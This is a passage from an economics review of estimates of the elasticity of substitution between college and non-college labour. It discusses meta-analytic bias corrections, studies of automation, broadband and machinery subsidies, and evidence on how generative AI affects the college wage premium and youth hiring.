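| 0.25 | 0.1 | 4.00 | 1.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 1.33 | 0.18 |

No results have been suppressed here, and the average estimate of 1/σ implies a σ of 2. But a regression of σ on its standard error still shows a strong relationship, which is mistaken for publication bias, and the correction lowers σ to 1.1. Methods that favour the most precise estimates also understate σ, because here the most precise estimates of σ are the lowest. Since more than half of the 729 estimates were inverted, this probably explains much of the working paper's fall from 1.9 to 1.

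Converting a direct estimate of σ into 1/σ also creates an artificial link between the inverse and its standard error. A cleaner approach would correct each group of studies in the form the researchers estimated, σ or 1/σ, and then combine the results.

*The Elasticity of Substitution between Native and Immigrant Labor*, a later meta-analysis by Kantova, Havranek and colleagues, found publication bias in the same direction for a related elasticity. Across 1,091 estimates from 41 studies, less precise studies reported lower elasticities, and correcting for selective reporting raised the implied elasticity from about 13 to about 22. The corrected figure implies that immigration lowers the relative wages of competing workers by about 40 per cent less than the uncorrected figure does.

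The published correction for σ may go too far, however. It still assumes that, without selective reporting, precise and imprecise studies would report the same 1/σ on average. Better research designs can violate that assumption. Ciccone and Peri's instruments, for example, raised the estimate of 1/σ from about 0.33 to 0.67, and instruments also increase standard errors. A test for publication bias would treat such a large, imprecise estimate as suspect, although it comes from the more credible method.

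Havranek and colleagues raised this possibility in the working paper, where estimates of σ that used instruments tended to be smaller. They judged that they had probably understated publication bias. For estimates of 1/σ, the same pattern means that the correction probably overstates the bias and makes the corrected σ too high.

Noise in the data could have a similar effect. Francis's regression on yearly changes has a coefficient near zero, perhaps because of measurement error, but a smaller standard error than Katz and Murphy's. A correction that gives more weight to the more precise estimate would therefore shift the result towards a very high σ. The later adjustment for attenuation is meant to reverse this, but it works only if the comparison between direct and inverted estimates is reliable.

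The estimate of 3.7 is also imprecise. Behar reports a 95 per cent confidence interval about 18 wide. If that interval is symmetric in 1/σ, it runs from about 2 to about 20, which would match the published lower bound of 2. Most of this width comes from inverting 1/σ to get σ, since 1/σ would lie between 0.05 and 0.49. Behar's own interpretation is that the coefficient on supply equals σ − 2, so the fully corrected coefficient of −0.27 would imply a short-run σ of 1.7.

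The published version removes the main statistical argument for using a σ below 1 in a model, and it gives modellers a reason to test values well above 1.5. It gives weaker support for choosing 4 over 2 or 3. The lower bound of 2 is also uncertain, because it depends on a correction that may be too large.

### Why the estimates differ

The working paper also examined which features of a study go with a higher or lower σ, holding other features constant. The largest and most consistent differences were these:

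| Feature of the study | Difference in σ |
|---|---|
| Inverts its estimate | +1.55 |
| Uses monthly, quarterly or half-yearly data instead of annual data | +0.98 |
| Controls for time, for example with a demand trend | +0.63 |
| Removes permanent differences between places, industries or groups | +0.52 |
| Covers a developing country | −0.33 |
| Uses instruments | −0.38 |
| Controls for industry | −1.20 |
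| Uses a one-level CES function instead of a translog or other non-CES formula | −1.75 |

Several of these choices change σ by more than 0.6, the difference between 0.9 and 1.5. The choice of formula alone changes it by 1.75, so part of the disagreement between studies comes from assumptions about production and would persist even with the same data.

The lower σ for developing countries is the most useful of these results because the revised, published version also finds it. On Behar's figures, the estimate for developing countries is 2.1, with a narrower interval than for all countries. A model of automation in India or Brazil should therefore not simply use an American value.

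The other differences are harder to interpret because the working paper measured them in σ. Leaving out growing demand for graduates should push the supply coefficient towards zero and so raise σ, yet studies that control for time report higher values than those that don't. One possible reason is that without a trend the coefficient often has the wrong sign. Inverting it then gives a negative σ, which lowers the average.

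Some differences in the raw averages disappeared when Havranek and colleagues controlled for other features. Estimates no longer differed systematically between college, high-school and occupational definitions of skill. The mean estimate was 2.45 in published studies and 1.18 in unpublished ones, but that difference also disappeared, which is consistent with researchers selecting results before they submit a paper.

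They also found no systematic difference between short-run and long-run estimates. This is weak evidence against the view that σ rises over decades as firms change their technology. They counted an estimate as short-run only if it came from yearly or similar changes, or from the short-run part of a model that separates the two horizons. They counted the other 674 of the 729 estimates as long-run, including those from regressions like Katz and Murphy's, which Bils and colleagues regard as short-run.

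### Errors that the studies share

Averaging many studies reduces random error but does not remove an error they share. Suppose the true coefficient on supply is −0.25, which implies a σ of 4, and 25 studies all assume a path of demand that pushes their estimates to −0.6. If each has an independent standard error of 0.15, the average will be close to −0.6 with a standard error of 0.03. The confidence interval for σ will run from about 1.5 to 1.9 and exclude the true value of 4. A correction for publication bias will not help, because the most precise studies contain the same error.

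Havranek and colleagues' dataset includes Katz and Murphy's article, its extension by Autor, Katz and Kearney, and Goldin and Katz's book, which all use overlapping years of the same American wage series and similar assumptions about demand. They accounted for the relationship between estimates within a study, but treating separate studies as independent still exaggerates how much information the studies contain when they use the same data.

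Comparing studies can reveal the effect of a flaw only if some of them avoid it and the reviewer records which ones. The working paper records whether a study controls for time, but it treats a linear trend and one that bends in 1992 as the same control, although they give very different values of σ. It also records whether a study uses instruments, but not whether they are strong or whether the reason for trusting them is convincing. A variable for the minimum wage would also reveal little if hardly any study included it.

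The pooled mean of 4 also matches the long-run value that Bils and colleagues obtained from fifty years of growth in schooling. This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because the meta-analysis mixes studies of different time horizons and groups of workers, and the bias correction that produced the 4 did not separate two-year effects from thirty-year effects.

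## Direct measurements of robots, computers and broadband

Most studies of the skill premium infer technological change from a trend in wages, and averaging many of them cannot correct a shared mistake about that trend. Other researchers have followed particular technologies as they arrived and measured what happened to the pay and jobs of each skill group. Their studies can show whether a technology favoured graduates without assuming a value of σ. But they can't estimate σ, because that requires a change in the relative supply of graduates while technology stays the same, and these studies observe a change in technology while relative supply stays the same.

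### Task displacement in 500 groups of workers

The broadest of these studies is Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022). They divided American workers into 500 groups by sex, age, education, ethnicity and immigrant status, then estimated how much of each group's work machines took over between 1980 and 2016.

Nobody records such losses task by task, so Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred them from the fall in labour's share of income in each industry. In one version they used the whole fall, and in another only the part associated with the adoption of robots, specialised machinery and software. They divided the fall among groups of workers according to how much routine work each group had done in that industry. Suppose labour's share falls by 10 per cent in car making. A group that earns a quarter of its pay there, and is twice as likely as the average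 car worker to do routine work, loses 0.25 × 2 × 10, or 5 per cent, of its tasks.

For every 10 percentage points of additional task displacement, a group's wages grew by about 16 per cent less over the whole period. Displacement accounts for 50 to 70 per cent of the differences in wage growth between US groups. The relationship held when Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for firms' growing market power and the decline of unions. It is still a correlation, however, and could partly reflect anything else that hurt people in routine jobs in the same industries.

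This result concerns only relative wages, because a comparison between groups cannot detect changes that raised or lowered everyone's pay. It also does not measure σ directly. In the task model, losing a share δ of its work lowers a group's relative wage by δ/σ, so a fall of 16 per cent for 10 points of displacement would imply an elasticity of about 0.6. But that figure depends on how accurately the fall in labour's share measures lost tasks. It would also be too low if something else reduced the same groups' wages, because the estimated effect of displacement would then be too large.

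To calculate absolute wages, Acemoglu and Restrepo also had to account for the productivity gain from automation and the competition between displaced workers and other workers. For this general-equilibrium step, they assumed elasticities of 0.5 between tasks and 0.2 between the products of different industries, and a cost saving of 30 per cent on each automated task. They estimated how strongly groups compete for the same work from how similar their jobs and schooling are, rather than assuming a σ between college and high-school workers.

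Displaced workers compete with other groups for jobs, which spreads some of their losses to those groups. With this competition included, automation explains about half of the change in the wage structure. It lowered the real wages of men without a high-school diploma by nearly 9 per cent, while raising productivity by less than 4 per cent over 36 years. The estimates of these absolute losses depend more on assumptions than the estimates of relative losses do. For example, the absolute losses would be smaller if machines cut costs by more than the assumed 30 per cent.

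### Broadband in Norway

In the early 2000s, a Norwegian public programme brought broadband to different municipalities in different years because its funding was limited. Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015), in *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*, used these differences in timing to measure broadband's effect on workers between 2001 and 2007. They controlled for permanent differences between municipalities and for nationwide changes each year. The order of the rollout was largely unrelated to a municipality's industries, skill mix or earlier wage growth. Cities tended to get broadband sooner in the first two years, but excluding the largest cities did not change the conclusions.

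The table shows the estimated effect of going from no households with access to broadband to all of them having it.

| Education | Hourly wage | Employment rate |
|---|---|---|
| College degree | +2.0% | +2.3 points |
| High school only | −0.8% | +0.4 points |
| No high-school diploma | −1.1% | −0.4 points |

Only three of the six effects are statistically significant: the two gains for graduates and the wage loss for people who had not finished high school. When Akerman and colleagues combined everyone without a degree into one unskilled group, its wages fell by a statistically insignificant 0.6 per cent and its employment did not change. The evidence that broadband favoured graduates is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harmed non-graduates in general.

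The study measures absolute wages and employment, but only compared with places that did not yet have broadband. If broadband lowered the pay of unskilled workers throughout Norway, for instance because connected firms took customers from firms elsewhere, the comparison would miss that part of the loss.

With two skill groups, broadband raised the premium by about 2.4 log points and the relative employment of graduates by about the same amount. The ratio of these changes describes how graduates' willingness to work responds to pay, not σ, because broadband increased the demand for graduates and higher pay drew more of them into work. By Katz and Murphy's measure, relative demand grew by 2.4 + 2.4σ, which is 4.3 log points if σ is 0.8, 6 if it is 1.5 and 12 if it is 4. Even when researchers observe the technology directly, they need a value for σ to calculate the shift in demand if wages have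 changed.

Akerman and colleagues also estimated production functions for firms, using the Cobb–Douglas form, which fixes σ at 1. Any skill bias therefore has to appear as a change in the weights on the two kinds of labour. A 1 per cent increase in skilled labour raised a firm's output by 0.14 per cent without broadband and by 0.21 per cent with full availability. If the true σ is above 1, hiring more graduates would also increase their measured weight, even if broadband did not change how firms produce. But the pattern was similar when Akerman and colleagues held each firm's inputs at their 2001 levels, which makes that explanation less likely.

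In the short run, only about 20 per cent of the increase in graduates' marginal product reached their wages. This is close to the quarter that Carneiro and colleagues estimated from Norway's new colleges. The canonical model assumes that the whole increase reaches wages. If most of the gain stays with firms for some years, the skill premium understates how much a new technology has raised graduates' relative productivity.

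Broadband's effect on pay depended on workers' tasks as well as their education. A 10-percentage-point increase in availability raised the pay of workers whose jobs involved a lot of abstract work, such as analysis and problem solving, by 0.9 per cent relative to those whose jobs involved little. It lowered the relative pay of workers in highly routine jobs by 0.2 per cent. These effects hardly changed when Akerman and colleagues compared people with the same level of education. Broadband may therefore have helped some non-graduates who solve technical problems and hurt some graduates in routine administration.

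Firms that adopted broadband soonest already employed more graduates and used more computers. Estimates of how broadband changed production come from these firms and so may overstate its effect on later adopters.

### Subsidised machines in Finland

Physical machinery had a different effect on small and medium-sized Finnish manufacturers. In *Winners and Losers of Technology Grants*, Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri (2025) studied firms that applied for European Union subsidies between 1994 and 2018, mostly for robots, computer-controlled cutting machines or similar equipment. They compared grant winners with unsuccessful applicants from five years before the application to five years after.

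Officials rejected only about 15 per cent of applications, sometimes because a firm was in financial trouble, so the rejected firms might have grown more slowly anyway. To reduce this problem, Hirvonen and colleagues used machine learning to estimate each firm's chance of approval from the officials' written evaluations, and compared firms with similar chances. The accepted and rejected firms had also followed similar paths before they applied. Comparisons with firms that never applied, and between firms on either side of a size threshold in the programme's rules, gave similar results.

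Winning a grant raised employment by 23 per cent, but the researchers detected no change in the share of highly educated workers, average years of schooling or the share of production workers. Revenue grew, but productivity and labour's share of income did not change noticeably. The firms needed machinists and welders before and after they bought the machines.

The applications suggest why, since 74 per cent described plans to expand, for example by making new products, and only 14 per cent mentioned motives to do with the workforce. One piston manufacturer bought a robot and a computer-controlled machine because its old equipment could not make the pistons it wanted to sell. The few firms that set out to automate increased their demand for skilled workers. The absence of skill bias on average therefore reflects how these firms used their machines, and does not contradict models in which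 automation displaces unskilled labour.

*New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand* (Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri, 2022), an earlier version of the study, presented the results as evidence about advanced technologies in general. In the later version, the interpretation is more cautious. The average grant was only about 80,000 euros, and grants typically went to firms adding to equipment that was already modern. The results may not apply to mass production, where cutting costs matters more than making specialised products.

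Hirvonen and colleagues also looked at Finnish manufacturers outside the programme. Industries that invested more in machinery did not change their mix of skills more than others did, but those that invested more in information technology increased their share of skilled workers. This is only a correlation, but it fits the Norwegian results and suggests that Krusell and colleagues' single category of "equipment" combines technologies with different effects.

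The main Finnish results concern employment and the mix of skills. Economists can't use them to estimate σ, because winners and losers hire from the same labour market at much the same wages, but this makes relative demand easier to measure. When relative wages are the same in both groups of firms, any difference in how their skill mix changes equals the shift in relative demand, whatever σ is. If the machines had led firms to employ 3 per cent more graduates per non-graduate, relative demand would have risen by 3 per cent. Economists would need σ only to predict how wages would change if every firm did the same. With a fixed supply of graduates, the premium would rise by about 3.8 per cent at a σ of 0.8, by 2 per cent at 1.5 and by 0.8 per cent at 4.

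### From adopting firms to the whole economy

A technology can raise the relative demand for graduates without changing the mix of workers in any firm. Suppose a firm with 40 graduates and 60 non-graduates buys new machines and grows by 20 per cent. Its rival, which has 20 graduates and 80 non-graduates, loses customers and shrinks by 20 per cent.

| | Graduates before | Non-graduates before | Graduates after | Non-graduates after |
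|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting firm | 40 | 60 | 48 | 72 |
| Rival | 20 | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| Both firms | 60 | 140 | 64 | 136 |

Neither firm has changed its ratio of graduates to non-graduates, but the ratio for the two firms combined has risen by nearly 10 per cent. If the supply of workers is fixed, the skill premium has to rise until employers want the original mix again, by about 6 per cent if σ is 1.5 and just over 2 per cent if σ is 4. Finnish firms that won grants employed moderately more graduates than firms that never applied, so their growth may have shifted demand towards graduates in this way.

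The example also shows how comparing firms can mislead about jobs. Total employment stayed at 200, but the adopting firm grew by 20 per cent and its rival shrank by 20 per cent. A researcher using the rival as a control group would therefore conclude that the machines raised employment by 40 per cent.

Robots in France had a similar effect. Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo found in *Competing with Robots* (2020) that only 598 of about 55,000 French manufacturers adopted robots between 2010 and 2015, but these firms employed a fifth of the workers. The adopters hired more people, although production workers became a smaller share of their staff. Their competitors lost jobs, and robot adoption was associated with lower employment overall. The Finnish researchers found little evidence of such spillovers, perhaps because the firms they studied make specialised parts that few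 others sell.

Comparisons between firms are even less informative about wages. If robots displace welders, the welders look for work elsewhere, and their competition for jobs lowers welders' pay at firms with and without robots. A comparison of the two kinds of firm would then show no difference in pay, even though robots had lowered it at both.

The elasticity also differs between a firm and the economy. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval showed how to combine substitution within factories with the movement of customers between them. They studied capital and labour, but the same reasoning applies to skill, because firms that employ many graduates can take customers from other firms when graduates become cheaper. For simplicity, assume that everyone in the table's two firms earns the same before the machines arrive. If σ within each firm is 1 and the elasticity of substitution between their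 products is 4, the elasticity for the two firms together is about 1.14. It would be further above the elasticity within each firm if their mixes of workers differed more.

### Expert and inexpert tasks

Akerman and colleagues classify tasks as abstract, routine or manual. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that automation's effect on pay also depends on whether a task is one of the more expert or less expert parts of a particular job. The same task can be expert work in one occupation and inexpert work in another, so one technology can make some people's skills less valuable and other people's more valuable.

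Lecture slides from MIT Economics (2026) set out the predictions for an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks:

| Tasks automated | Productivity | Average expertise | Employment | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Up | Down | Up | Unchanged or down |
| Inexpert | Up | Up | Unchanged or down | Up |

If machines do a job's expert tasks, more people can do the rest, and their competition holds down pay. Thompson's example, reported by MIT Sloan, is taxi driving. Satellite navigation meant drivers no longer had to know a city's streets, so many more people became drivers and pay fell. If machines do the inexpert tasks instead, the job becomes more specialised and fewer people qualify for it.

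To test this, Autor and Thompson used the wording of job descriptions to measure how the expertise required in more than 300 American occupations changed between 1980 and 2018. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative reports that, as predicted, wages rose and employment fell in occupations that lost inexpert tasks, while the opposite happened in occupations that lost expert tasks. This helps explain why automating routine work has often reduced employment in an occupation but raised the pay of those who stayed.

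Autor and Thompson, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), write that removing expert tasks predicts "relative wage declines in an occupation". A relative decline does not mean that unskilled workers lose. A kitchen porter who becomes a taxi driver may earn more, even though taxi drivers as a group earn less than they used to. Average pay can also fall without anyone taking a pay cut, because the new drivers have less experience than the old ones.

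Cases where employment rises as wages fall show a weakness in models that treat automation only as a fall in demand for the workers affected, because such models predict that pay and employment will fall together. The results do not give a σ for the two education groups, for two reasons. First, the pattern looks like an increase in supply, which researchers need to estimate an elasticity, but automation also makes the remaining workers more productive, so demand for their labour shifts at the same time. Second, the comparison is between occupations, many of which employ both graduates and non-graduates.

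### New work

Technology also creates new kinds of jobs. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (2026), David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller identified these jobs from titles new to the US Census Bureau's list of occupations. They compared the wages of people in new and existing work, using census records for 1940 and 1950 and survey data for 2011–2023.

The NBER digest article *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026) reports that new work pays 1.8 log points more than existing work for people with similar characteristics in the same detailed occupation, industry and county. This advantage is about four times as large for new work linked to a technology as for other new work. Job titles introduced between 2000 and 2018 pay 4.7 log points more, while those from the 1970s pay slightly less than older work. Autor and coauthors attribute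 this pattern to the scarcity of new expertise, which declines as more people acquire it. But the comparison is between titles of different ages in the same recent years, so the pattern could also arise if the new jobs of the 1970s paid less from the start.

Younger and more educated workers are more likely to do new work. Among otherwise similar workers, people with advanced degrees are 2.9 percentage points more likely to do it than high-school graduates. New work pays 1.8 log points more, so this difference directly adds only about 0.05 log points (2.9 per cent of 1.8) to the skill premium. Even if all new work paid 9 per cent more, as the most recent technology-linked titles do, the difference would add less than 0.3 log points.

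The total effect could be much larger. If new jobs draw graduates away from existing ones, employers have to pay more to keep those who remain, and graduates' wages rise in both kinds of work. The comparison misses this shared increase because it measures only the wages of people doing new work relative to those of people doing existing work. For the same reason, it does not measure σ or the effect on the absolute wages of unskilled workers.

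Hassan and colleagues traced 6,259 technologies through patents, Wikipedia and 300 million job advertisements to measure how the demand for graduates changes as a technology ages. According to NBER, 57 per cent of the jobs linked to a technology require a degree when it first appears, compared with 34 per cent eighty years later, so the ratio of graduate to non-graduate jobs falls from 1.33 to 0.52. Since employers hiring for old and new technologies face the same wages, this difference in relative demand does not depend on σ. But it may partly reflect the type of technology rather than its age, because software may always need more graduates than machines invented eighty years ago.

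In their model, younger workers' faster learning of new technologies also accounts for half of the additional rise in the college premium among the young. Card and Lemieux attributed that rise to the scarcity of young graduates when they estimated the elasticity of substitution between age groups at about 5. If technology raised young graduates' pay just as they became scarcer, the true elasticity is higher.

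## Trials and labour-market data on generative AI

Generative AI can write, program and analyse, tasks that employers have mostly given to graduates. If it takes over such work, the skill premium should narrow at any σ. If it mainly makes graduates more productive, the premium widens when σ is above 1 and narrows when σ is below 1. Some economists have given AI tools to workers of different skill levels and measured how much more each produced. Others have tracked pay and employment since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

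### Trials with workers of different skill

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 agents who provided customer support by online chat for a business software company. In 2020 and 2021, the company introduced an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3, which suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore. Some agents got it months before others, so the researchers could compare agents with and without it at the same date. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 per cent on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30 per cent, while the best agents became only slightly faster and their answers got slightly worse. A likely reason is that the model had learned from past chats which replies worked, so its suggestions spread the best agents' methods to everyone else.

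Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found a similar pattern in 2023, in a trial that is now mainly of historical interest. They gave 453 professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases, and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT cut writing time by 40 per cent, raised quality by 18 per cent and narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker writers.

All of Noy and Zhang's participants had degrees, and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond compared people doing the same job. Guillermo Cruces and coauthors (2026) compared education groups directly. They asked 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 to solve a business problem, some with an AI assistant and some without. The better-educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher without the assistant but only 0.14 higher with it, so AI closed about three-quarters of the gap. This was a single exercise, and the effect at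 work may be smaller because employers also pay graduates to decide which problem to solve and to notice when an answer is wrong.

The narrowing may also depend on people still having the tool. In a field experiment led by David Autor, patent lawyers trained with an AI assistant and later worked without it. Senior lawyers kept their gains but juniors on average did not, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Graduate Premium* (2026). The customer-support agents, by contrast, kept some of their gains when the assistant was temporarily unavailable.

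### Why a smaller productivity gap does not reveal σ

Suppose a novice solves 2 problems an hour and an expert solves 3. An assistant that raises the novice's rate by 30 per cent and leaves the expert's unchanged cuts the expert's lead from 50 to 15 per cent. Customers don't mind who solves a problem, so one expert can replace 1.5 novices without the assistant and 1.15 with it. The employer can swap one kind of worker for the other without limit at either rate, so the elasticity of substitution between them within this job is infinite in both cases, even though the assistant narrows the productivity gap.

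Like the studies of robots and broadband, trials leave the relative supply of skilled and unskilled labour unchanged, so they don't show whether employers would choose a different mix of workers if wages changed.

Economists need σ to turn a trial's result into a forecast of wages. Suppose AI makes non-graduates 10 per cent more productive relative to graduates throughout the economy. By the premium equation, the skill premium then rises by 2.5 per cent if σ is 0.8, but falls by 3.3 per cent if it is 1.5 and by 7.5 per cent if it is 4. Anyone who concludes from the trials that AI will narrow the premium is therefore assuming that σ is above 1.

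AI could also change σ. If an AI assistant lets people without degrees do work that used to require a degree, employers can replace graduates more easily when graduates become expensive. Cruces and coauthors' result suggests this is possible, but to confirm it, researchers would have to show that employers' choice between graduates and non-graduates had become more sensitive to relative pay.

### From assistants to agents

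In all these trials, people did the work with help from AI. AI agents can now complete whole assignments, including software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The older results apply best to jobs in which an employee still makes each decision. Even for those jobs, the estimated gains are out of date, because GPT-3's suggestions added little to what the best support staff already knew, and a stronger model's might add more.

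An AI agent that works alone can benefit different people than an assistant does. A support centre might receive 700 simple queries a day, which anyone can answer, and 300 hard ones that need experience. An assistant helps novices with both. An agent that answers the simple queries by itself removes most of the novices' work and leaves the experts' work untouched. Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamás reach a similar conclusion in a theoretical model. According to the summary in IESE's *How AI is depressing wages and job mobility* (2025), greater autonomy puts the least knowledgeable workers most at risk, while the most knowledgeable specialise in solving harder problems.

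The least knowledgeable people in a job exposed to AI may well be graduates. If AI agents do the work of junior analysts and programmers, inequality among graduates can grow while the gap between graduates and non-graduates shrinks.

### The fall in the American premium

*The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), by José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín, reports that people in the United States with at least a bachelor's degree earned 87 per cent more than those without one in 2022 and 78 per cent more in 2026, a fall in the log premium from 0.626 to 0.575. The figures are based on hourly pay in the Current Population Survey for people aged 16 to 64. After inflation, graduates' pay fell by about 2 per cent and other workers' pay rose by about 3.3 per cent, according to The College Investor's *Student Debt Hit $1.86 Trillion As The Payoff From A College Degree Shrinks*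 (2026). Higher pay for non-graduates therefore accounts for about three-fifths of the fall in the premium.

Estimates differ on whether the college wage premium was already falling when this period began. In *Falling College Wage Premiums by Race and Ethnicity* (2023), excerpted on the blog The Dangerous Economist, Bengali, Valletta, Zhao and Marcus Sander found that it had "declined notably since the pandemic" because high-school graduates' pay had started growing faster. In their later study, Bengali, Valletta and Zhao found that it had risen slightly between the pandemic and 2023. Katz, using another version of the data, describes it as flat since 2015.

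The difference between hourly and weekly pay is probably part of the explanation. The later study divides annual earnings by weeks worked, so changes in weekly hours also affect its results. If non-graduates' hourly pay rises by 5 per cent but they work 4 per cent fewer hours a week, their weekly pay hardly changes. The study also covers only full-time workers aged 25 to 64. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín include many young people outside that group who have a high-school education and whose pay rose most after the pandemic. The weekly series ends in 2023, so it can't rule out a fall between then and 2026. But it suggests that the size of the fall depends on whose pay researchers count and how they measure it.

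### Did relative demand for graduates fall?

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín go further and conclude that relative demand for graduates has shrunk, for the first time over several years in a series that starts in 1914. The College Investor reports that demand fell in every year from 2022 to 2026 in their model, and that they blame this fall, instead of an oversupply of graduates, for the lower premium. Like Katz and Murphy's measure, this kind of accounting depends on σ. The change in relative demand between 2022 and 2026 is

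change in relative demand = growth of relative supply − 0.051·σ

The premium fell by 5.1 log points, so demand fell only if σ is greater than the growth of relative supply, in log points, divided by 5.1. That threshold is about 0.8 if relative supply grew by 4 log points over the four years, and about 2.4 if it grew by 12.

After 1979, the relative supply of American college workers grew by an average of 2.13 per cent a year, according to a summary of Autor, Goldin and Katz's data on the research website Empirical Economics of AI. At that rate, it would have grown by 8.5 log points in four years. The table shows the implied change in relative demand over those four years, in log points, for this rate of supply growth and two others.

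| σ | Supply grows 1% a year | Supply grows 2.13% a year | Supply grows 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.1 | +4.4 | +7.9 |
| 1.5 | −3.7 | +0.9 | +4.4 |
| 4 | −16.4 | −11.9 | −8.4 |

Relative demand fell sharply at any of these rates of supply growth if σ is 4, but was flat or still growing if σ is 0.8. At the conventional σ of 1.5, whether demand rose or fell depends on the rate of supply growth. At the long-run average rate, demand barely changed. In that case the growing number of graduates would by itself have lowered the premium by 5.7 log points, slightly more than it actually fell, so "oversupply" would be a fair description.

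Goldin and Katz's preferred equation, which also starts in 1914, has a σ of about 1.6. If Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín used a similar value, their conclusion requires that relative supply grew by less than about 2 per cent a year, which is plausible but leaves little margin. The bottom row is the least suitable for this period, because four years is too short for firms to make most of the adjustments that could raise σ to 4.

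A slowdown in demand growth is easier to establish than a decline in demand. Compared with a period in which supply grew at the same rate and the premium was flat, demand grew more slowly after 2022 by 1 percentage point a year if σ is 0.8, 1.9 points if it is 1.5 and 5.1 points if it is 4. These differences do not depend on the rate of supply growth.

### How much of the fall AI explains

To estimate AI's share of the fall in the premium, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín used an index by Tyna Eloundou and coauthors that rates occupations from 0 to 1 by how many of their tasks a large language model could do or speed up. In 2022 the average graduate's occupation scored 0.473 and the average non-graduate's 0.302. By 2026, wages in a fully exposed occupation had fallen by 0.086 log units relative to an occupation with no exposure. Multiplying this by the 0.171 gap between the two average scores gives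 about 0.015 log units, or roughly 28 per cent of the fall.

This calculation does not need a value for σ, because it adds up observed differences in pay. But estimating how much work AI has taken over does require one. In the task model, automating graduates' work lowers the premium by the share automated divided by σ. A fall of 0.015 would mean that AI had taken over about 1.2 per cent of graduates' work if σ is 0.8, 2.2 per cent if it is 1.5 and 5.9 per cent if it is 4.

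Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín describe the result as non-causal, and it could be wrong in either direction. If something else held back pay in office jobs after 2022, the calculation attributes that effect to AI. But graduates who cannot find work as programmers may become teachers or managers and hold down pay there, and the comparison between occupations misses that loss because it treats the less exposed ones as unaffected.

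The same team has a more detailed study of occupations. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, covered American industries that rely on office work, such as finance, information and professional services. They compared occupations at the 10th percentile of exposure with those at the 90th:

| Measure of pay | Difference in the more exposed occupations |
|---|---|
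| Median hourly wage, official survey, 2025 | −4.9% |
| Wages in job advertisements, 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting wages, 2026 | −10.8% |

The larger figures for advertisements and starting wages are to be expected, because pay for new jobs normally reacts before pay for existing employees. Starting wages are the weakest of the three measures, since the data company Revelio estimates many of them from the job title, firm and location. Azar and colleagues allowed for separate trends in each industry and for how easily people can do a job from home. They detected no change in employment. *AI Is Already Eroding Wages*, an earlier version of the paper from December 2025, called the evidence causal. In the abstract of the later version, Azar and colleagues mostly write that exposure "is associated with" lower pay, but they still conclude that exposure to generative AI has hurt workers' wages.

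They also found that moves from job to job in exposed occupations fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of their previous level, and that workers became less likely to leave when pay was low. Employers in these occupations may therefore have gained more power to hold down wages. The canonical model assumes that each group earns its marginal product, so a fall in wages caused by employers' power would appear in it as a fall in demand. If 1 of the 5.1 log points came from employers' power, the demand accounting would overstate the fall in demand by σ log points, or 4 log points at a σ of 4.

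Graduates' advantage has also shrunk within occupations exposed to generative AI. In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026) used the Current Population Survey up to June 2026 to compare the most exposed quarter of occupations with the least exposed quarter. Before ChatGPT, each additional year of schooling was associated with 7.5 log points more pay in the most exposed group. Afterwards, this return fell by 0.55 log points relative to the change in the least exposed group, or 2.2 log points for four years of college. The calculation that gave 28 per cent omits this loss because it applies one effect to everyone in an occupation.

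Levy Yeyati and colleagues ran the same test on the start of the pandemic instead of the release of ChatGPT, and found no fall in the return to schooling. They argue that the return fell after ChatGPT's release because AI supplies codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach, and so competes directly with what workers learned at school. In their model, this lowers the return to schooling whatever the elasticity between codified knowledge and practical judgement. That elasticity, which they also call σ, is a different quantity from the one between graduates and non-graduates.

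### Hiring of young workers

Payroll records also show job losses, but mainly among the young. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees of American firms that use the payroll company ADP. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4 per cent.

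Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where they mostly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these as descriptive facts and list several weaknesses. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and it shrinks when they control for the level of education that occupations require. This last result matters for the skill premium but has two possible explanations. Employers may have turned away from graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, or because AI does the kind of work people learn to do at college.

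They found that firms had adjusted employment but not base pay, whereas Azar and colleagues found lower pay and no change in employment. The two studies measure different things. A payroll average mostly reflects people already in their jobs, whose pay employers seldom cut, while job advertisements show what a newcomer would get. A drop in hiring at age 22 also barely changes an occupation's total employment. The demand accounting can capture both kinds of adjustment if relative supply is measured in hours worked, as in Katz and Murphy's study. If firms employ 1 per cent fewer graduate hours, supply and therefore measured demand are 1 log point lower, whatever the value of σ.

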